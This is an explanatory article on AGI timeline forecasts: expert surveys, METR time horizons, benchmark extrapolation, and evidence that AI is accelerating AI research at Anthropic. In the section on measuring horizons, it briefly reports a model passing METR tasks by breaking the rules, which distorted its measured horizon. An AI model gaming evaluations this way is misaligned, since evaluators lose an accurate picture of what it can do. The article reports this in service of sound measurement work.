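LEAP, the expert panel the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, provides newer figures. It reports the experts' answers separately from those of its superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by forecasting world politics. Panelists take more time than most survey respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 44 minutes per survey, compared with about 15 minutes for Grace's survey. Panelists also wrote over 460,000 words of explanations in the first three rounds.

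Many of the same people answer in each round, so a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first round and the eighth, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

In the eighth round, the experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

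The question is about what the panelists will say, which may differ from what is true. Suppose a system meets the definition in 2040, but it takes three years of testing to convince half the panel. An expert who foresaw this should answer 2043. *Introducing LEAP* reported, from a similar question, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, including AI that outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute made a correction after a reader objected that this misreported the survey, because a forecast of what panelists will later say is not a probability that the event will happen.

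In a 2025 survey, a panel of experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave at most 30%.

### Forecasting platforms and people who follow AI closely

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its question about AGI has attracted nearly 2,000 responses. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. In February 2026 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, though both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, so they may be better informed, but the site may also attract people who already expect AGI soon.

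Two other groups have used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, gave about 28% by 2030. Because the definition was the same, wording can't explain the gap of nearly two decades. Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely than the superforecasters, but they also made their forecast after the release of ChatGPT and had given later dates in 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from expertise.

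People who work on AI safety give some of the earliest dates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk shared their answers to a survey of AI safety leaders. Its definition of AGI required AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median dates were 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance. Half of the respondents put the 50% date between 2031 and 2036, and nobody put it later than 2045. The definition includes a lot of manual work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer jobs.

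Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to build a career around its dangers and are unlikely to be invited to such a summit. The same problem affects an online survey that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. It loosely describes them as junior AI professionals with views common in the safety community. The survey's definition of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, which also makes an early date easier to defend.

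| Group | Date of forecast | Threshold | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI, by four conditions | 2033 |
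| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90% of jobs automatable | 2033 |
| Online volunteers | Winter 2024–25 | HLMI, cognitive tasks only | 2030 |

The safety leaders' threshold is in one way harder to meet than LEAP's, since it includes physical jobs, yet their median forecast is 17 years earlier. Different definitions alone therefore can't explain the spread. In January 2025, the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI even sooner, within two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. They can see unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

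### Whether people who build AI can forecast it

Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. A researcher can publish at the best AI conferences by knowing one type of algorithm very well, without thinking much about where the whole field is going. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, so there is no way to check whether events an expert gives a 50% chance happen half the time.

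The inconsistent answers support this objection. If researchers had a settled view of when HLMI would arrive, the expected wait wouldn't double when they had to give probabilities instead of years. AI Impacts also points out that experts' forecasts vary so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the combined forecast could still be good.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that AI experts underestimated progress and superforecasters were further off. This suggests that forecasting skill does not matter more than knowledge of AI when predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that both groups underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests.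 Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting near-term political and economic events, and 80,000 Hours doubts that this skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may not depend much on whether experts or superforecasters make them. When LEAP asked both groups the same question in the same weeks, their medians were three years apart. By comparison, two ways of asking about HLMI in the 2023 survey produced dates 17 years apart.

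AI Impacts argues that the surveys are useful even if nobody should rely on the exact numbers. Its reasoning is that a government deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up is already acting on a guess about the future, and thousands of fairly well-informed guesses may be better than the unstated guess of whoever makes that decision. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* takes a similar view of a University College London team's survey of over 4,000 researchers. The team valued the answers for what they showed about the concerns of people close to the technology, not as predictions.

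80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode. Passengers shouldn't board just because the other 70% disagree. The comparison assumes that the worried experts understand planes, but not that they know when the explosion will happen. The surveys are much better suited to this kind of argument than to predicting dates. They can't establish whether general AI is more likely in 2035 or 2060, but they show that many people who understand the technology take the earlier date seriously.

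## Extrapolating measured capabilities

Forecasters can rely less on expert opinion by measuring what AI systems can do and extending the trend in the results. The best-known forecasts of this kind use an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The evaluator METR introduced this measure in March 2025.

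### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long tasks take people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete them as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

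An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks its runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. The fit determines h and b. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h, and b measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

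METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope b of about 0.86. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. On a curve with that slope, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 10 minutes, but only 20% of those that take 250 minutes.

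A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

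### From seven months to less than four

In the original paper, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The blog emptysqua.re gives the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, as two seconds. Going from two seconds to 50 minutes is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. Over the six years between the two models, that is one doubling every 6.8 months. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

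The trend has since become steeper. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

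### Extending the line to a working month

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours in a working year of 2,000 hours. In spring 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at about 3.1 hours. That horizon would have to grow about 54-fold (167 ÷ 3.1), which is about 5.75 doublings. This would take about 40 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 23 months if it doubles every four.

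The November figure of a working week brings the target closer. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, METR's usual headline measure, 2.1 doublings remain. The spring calculation used 80% success, so the two aren't directly comparable. If 80% horizons are still a fifth as long as 50% horizons, GPT-6 Astra's is about 8 hours, which leaves 4.4 doublings. The recent rate in this table is four months per doubling for the spring figure and 3.6 months for the November figures.

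| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At seven months each | At the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 5.75 | 40 months (September 2029) | 23 months (April 2028) |
| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 2.1 | 14 months (early 2028) | 7 months (mid-2027) |
| 8 hours at 80% success (estimated), November 2026 | 4.4 | 31 months (mid-2029) | 16 months (March 2028) |

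The choice of success rate moves the forecast date by about 8 months at the recent growth rate and 16 months at the old one. The choice between the two growth rates moves the forecasts for 80% success by more than a year. METR does not report horizons for 99% success, which many jobs would require, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

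### When the tasks run out

A test can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. METR (2026) was already working to raise this limit when it introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

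Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes passed tasks by breaking the rules. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

The November update added tasks that METR expected to take people far longer. This extends the range of task lengths it can test, but Cotra points out that human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The overall trend is therefore better established than the latest measurement.

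### Whose time counts

METR's professionals are new to each task, as a freelancer or new employee would be. Someone who already knew the project would usually finish faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that person's work.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is probably harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings,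 which would move a forecast by about four months at the recent rate.

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart's slope would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The chart could also overstate recent progress. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

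Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models were in that range. It can't explain the fast doubling since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already 50 minutes.

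### Clean tests and messy work

Most jobs involve other people, unclear instructions and results that no program can check. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result. METR's *Notes* list a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which programs fix faults in real software. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests.

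In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous. Naam used another capability index to estimate that the best models would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale in September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon OpenAI found on real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the November update implies an 80% horizon closer to 8 hours, but that is still 40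 times OpenAI's figure.

Some of the remaining gap could come from requests that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even a small share of such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon, so a 12-minute horizon is compatible with a very capable agent. For example, if 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent that otherwise had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. At 19%, its 80% horizon would be about 15 minutes, and above 20% it couldn't reach 80% success at any length.

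Naam's evidence about the rate of progress is harder to dismiss, because a constant share of impossible tasks wouldn't change the doubling time. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend. Staff may have given the newer models harder work, and four months is a short period. If AI's horizon on messy work grows at METR's rate, a 40-fold gap is a delay of only about 19 months. If it grows much more slowly, the gap will keep widening and METR's trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do most jobs. METR's other research supports the more optimistic view, since it found similar exponential trends in several fields, although from very different starting levels.

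Naam used little data from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Progress on a single measure may speed up because of the particular tasks it contains, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four: METR's 50% horizon, a mathematics index, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2 and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025) that any one test stops distinguishing between models outside its range. For example, a weak model and a much weaker one may both score zero. To avoid this, the ECI combines many overlapping tests into one scale.

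Epoch AI built its mathematics index in a similar way. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the formula to the results of many models on many questions gives every model an ability score, even if no two models answered the same set of questions.

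Epoch AI then tested eight kinds of curve on each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added another model to the data and repeated this. The procedure tests how well a curve forecasts, whereas a curve fitted to all the data at once may only describe the past.

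Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines usually fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

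The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they are weak evidence about work that is harder to check. Several other curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate. Curves with similar predictions for the next six months can differ by decades on when AI will reach a distant threshold.

### A bend in OpenAI's pretraining record

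Pretraining loss measures ability without tasks, by how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reward training. One common version, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a log-perplexity of 1.39, and better predictions lower that number.

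In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) published OpenAI's log-perplexity results and proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR. The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same OpenAI code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means that the model gives the right piece of text about 17% more probability on average.

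The steep part of the line may mean that OpenAI has found much better ways to train models and may keep finding them. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. In that case, the steep part shows OpenAI catching up, and extending the line would be a mistake. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

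Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reward training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, a difference due largely to reward training.

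The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when loss fell abruptly but the ECI and another broad index, MCI, stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model could predict each piece of text better without making equally good use of a long chain of reasoning. Whatever the cause, a sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss does not mean that AI capabilities are improving seven times as fast.

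### No agreed horizon for general AI

None of the usual definitions of AGI specifies a time horizon. A month is a popular choice because many projects take about that long, but a forecaster could equally choose a year. That would add 3.6 doublings, which would take 13 months at the recent rate and 25 at the old one. As long as horizons keep doubling, disagreement about task length has a fairly small effect on the forecast date.

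The kind of task matters much more. METR's trend is most relevant to the superhuman AI researcher because AI research consists largely of programming and experiments, though this research also requires the judgement that models lacked when they designed tests for METR. The trend is much less informative about high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a single horizon can't represent general ability.

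The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. In a long project such as repairing a complicated program, each repair may reveal a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The months-long test of learning on the job therefore measures roughly what a month-long horizon should, but this kind of test takes the longest to run.

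Forecasters who extend a trend line also assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at a similar pace. Slower growth in the supply of chips could lengthen the doubling time. If AI does a growing share of AI research, the doubling time could shorten, and forecast dates based on a constant doubling time would be too late.

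## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this makes research faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models can speed up research further. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027, mainly because of new evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

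The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument does not establish how long each step would take. A smarter designer faces a harder problem because the easy improvements come first, and it may also have to wait for experiments to finish.

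### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Suppose automated researchers take 12 months to make their software twice as good. The better software then supplies e times as much research effort per month, but the next doubling takes d times as much effort as the last one. Therefore

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / e

Progress speeds up if e is greater than d and slows down if e is smaller. If d is 1.5 and e is 2, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before: 12 months, then 9, then just under 7. These times never add up to more than 48 months, however many doublings there are, so on paper the software would become infinitely good within four years. In reality some physical limit would stop it first. If e is only 1.2, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last: 12 months, then 15, then nearly 19.

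The value of e depends on experiments as well as thinking. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips, which a company can't multiply as quickly as it can copy software. Economists often use a Cobb–Douglas formula for work that needs two inputs. If labour and experiments matter equally, the formula is

research effort = √(labour × computation for experiments)

With a fixed supply of chips, software that does four times as much labour only doubles the research effort. If d is 1.5, progress speeds up only if each doubling of the software multiplies labour by more than 1.5², or 2.25.

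### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

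Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows AECI growing by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then. METR estimated that the newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, such as different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3 or 3.

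METR also acknowledged that its comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may have been unusually slow. The period also began before the release of reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to an earlier acceleration, so these models may account for part of the later speed-up.

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration without the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. The unreleased models' scores rule this out.

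METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so much of its effect so far has presumably come from helping human researchers.

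Outside readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models.

Anthropic's figures give some support to an estimate near two. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's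 early-warning threshold. But these figures and the AECI scores all come from one company. AECI also mostly covers tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, so the assessment doesn't show that AI is getting better at messy work twice as fast.

### How twice the progress could mean ten times the labour

AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

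Suppose better algorithms supply a share s of the normal growth in effective compute, and more training computation supplies the other 1 − s. To double the total from 1 to 2 without faster growth in computation, algorithms must supply 2 − (1 − s), which is 1 + s. They used to supply s, so algorithmic progress must run

(1 + s) / s times faster

If s is two thirds, this is 2.5 times. If s is one half, it is 3 times.

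Algorithmic progress depends on computation for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, as in the square-root formula. If the computation available for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a speed-up of 2.5–3 times requires 6.25 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra rounds the speed-up to 2–3 and gets a range of about 4 to 9.

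The *labour uplift* is the number of times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, at an uplift of four, the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings. An uplift of ten is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it added.

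Diminishing returns raise the estimate further. In the past, companies made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. When the pace of progress doubles, the easy ideas run out twice as fast, but the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide a growing uplift to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may have to be about tenfold after several months, but considers this very uncertain.

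The result is sensitive to the size of the speed-up. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The same calculation for the all-developer estimate of 1.4 gives about 1.3. The table shows the results of Cotra's steps for each figure, with s between one half and two thirds.

| Pace of progress due to AI | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift before diminishing returns |
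|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 1.7 | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |

The weight given to experiments matters just as much. If experiments are twice as important as labour, the uplift is the cube of the speed-up in algorithms instead of the square, so doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 16 to 27. If labour is twice as important as experiments, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of only 4 to 5. An uplift of ten is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that progress has sped up.

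### What productivity studies found

Researchers can also estimate labour uplift directly, by timing people or asking them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

METR believes that AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but it could not tell by how much from its later data. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who volunteered. It also struggled to measure how much time people spent on each task when they ran several AI agents at once.

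Self-reported gains are much larger. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Value is closer to what labour uplift is supposed to measure, since people may use AI to do many extra tasks that matter little. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to treat self-reports with caution.

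In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the size and framing of a staff survey about AI use, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In April, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were producing even a fourfold uplift. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelvefold. This is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but both numbers are too rough for the agreement to be strong evidence for either.

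Productivity can also be estimated by counting code, which doesn't require surveying researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Researchers do more than write code, and AI may write longer or worse code than a person would. If coding and the rest of the job matter equally, and the code is as good as before, the square-root formula gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa (2026) tried several economic models under similar assumptions and found a more than twofold uplift in all of them, although others at METR disagree.

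### The AI Futures Model and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project models the feedback loop mathematically. Its model estimates how much effective compute AI needs to become an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's software engineers. Better coding speeds up experiments. The model also includes *research taste*, the judgement needed to choose worthwhile experiments. As AI improves at both, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, so a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and then top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arrive sooner. Many of the model's parameters are uncertain, so the forecasters run it many times with different values and report how often each date comes up.

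At first the model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would become an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this method: nobody knows what time horizon would show that AI had reached this level, or whether any would, and people disagree about how quickly horizons will grow.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. On Kokotajlo's summer estimates, uplift has to rise from about 2 to about 20. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from about 1 to about 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. If each doubling took six months, AI would reach an uplift of about 20 in the autumn of 2028.

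The project's dates have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had lowered the 80% horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029.

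METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the dates again. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The forecasters used 1.7 as the speed-up due to AI and compared the results of several methods.

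| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

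These results are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and on data or staff reports from Anthropic. If the true speed-up were closer to 1.3, as in the all-developer calculation, several of the dates could be too early at once. But most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, and that omission would make their dates too late.

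### What the model got wrong

The speed-up was larger than the AI Futures Model had forecast. Kokotajlo's version had the fastest forecast progress of any on the team, yet AI sped up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 in less than 4% of its runs. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also predicted a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Lifland and colleagues considered changing the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what caused the error. They infer that each additional point on the capability index has recently multiplied research uplift by a larger factor than before. If so, extending the earlier relationship between test scores and research speed would underestimate both the current uplift and its growth.

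This makes the February 2027 date the hardest to trust. The forecasters got it by keeping the old model and discarding every run that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining runs have unusual combinations of parameters and may match the present for the wrong reasons. The dates also move later when the forecasters add a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating more sharply than that. A forecast of SAR sometime in 2027 has broader support than any particular month, but it still depends on the surge at Anthropic continuing.

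### Whether automated research would set off an explosion

Even if AI fully automates AI research in 2027, progress may not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate questions and divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

Recent evidence is most encouraging for the first step, since a moderate improvement in capability seems to have brought a large increase in labour. For the second step, progress has roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in the supply of chips. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, according to which extra labour would hardly help unless computation grew faster too. But a shortage of experiments could still arise later. Researchers may also need ever larger training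 runs to discover algorithms that work only at large scale.

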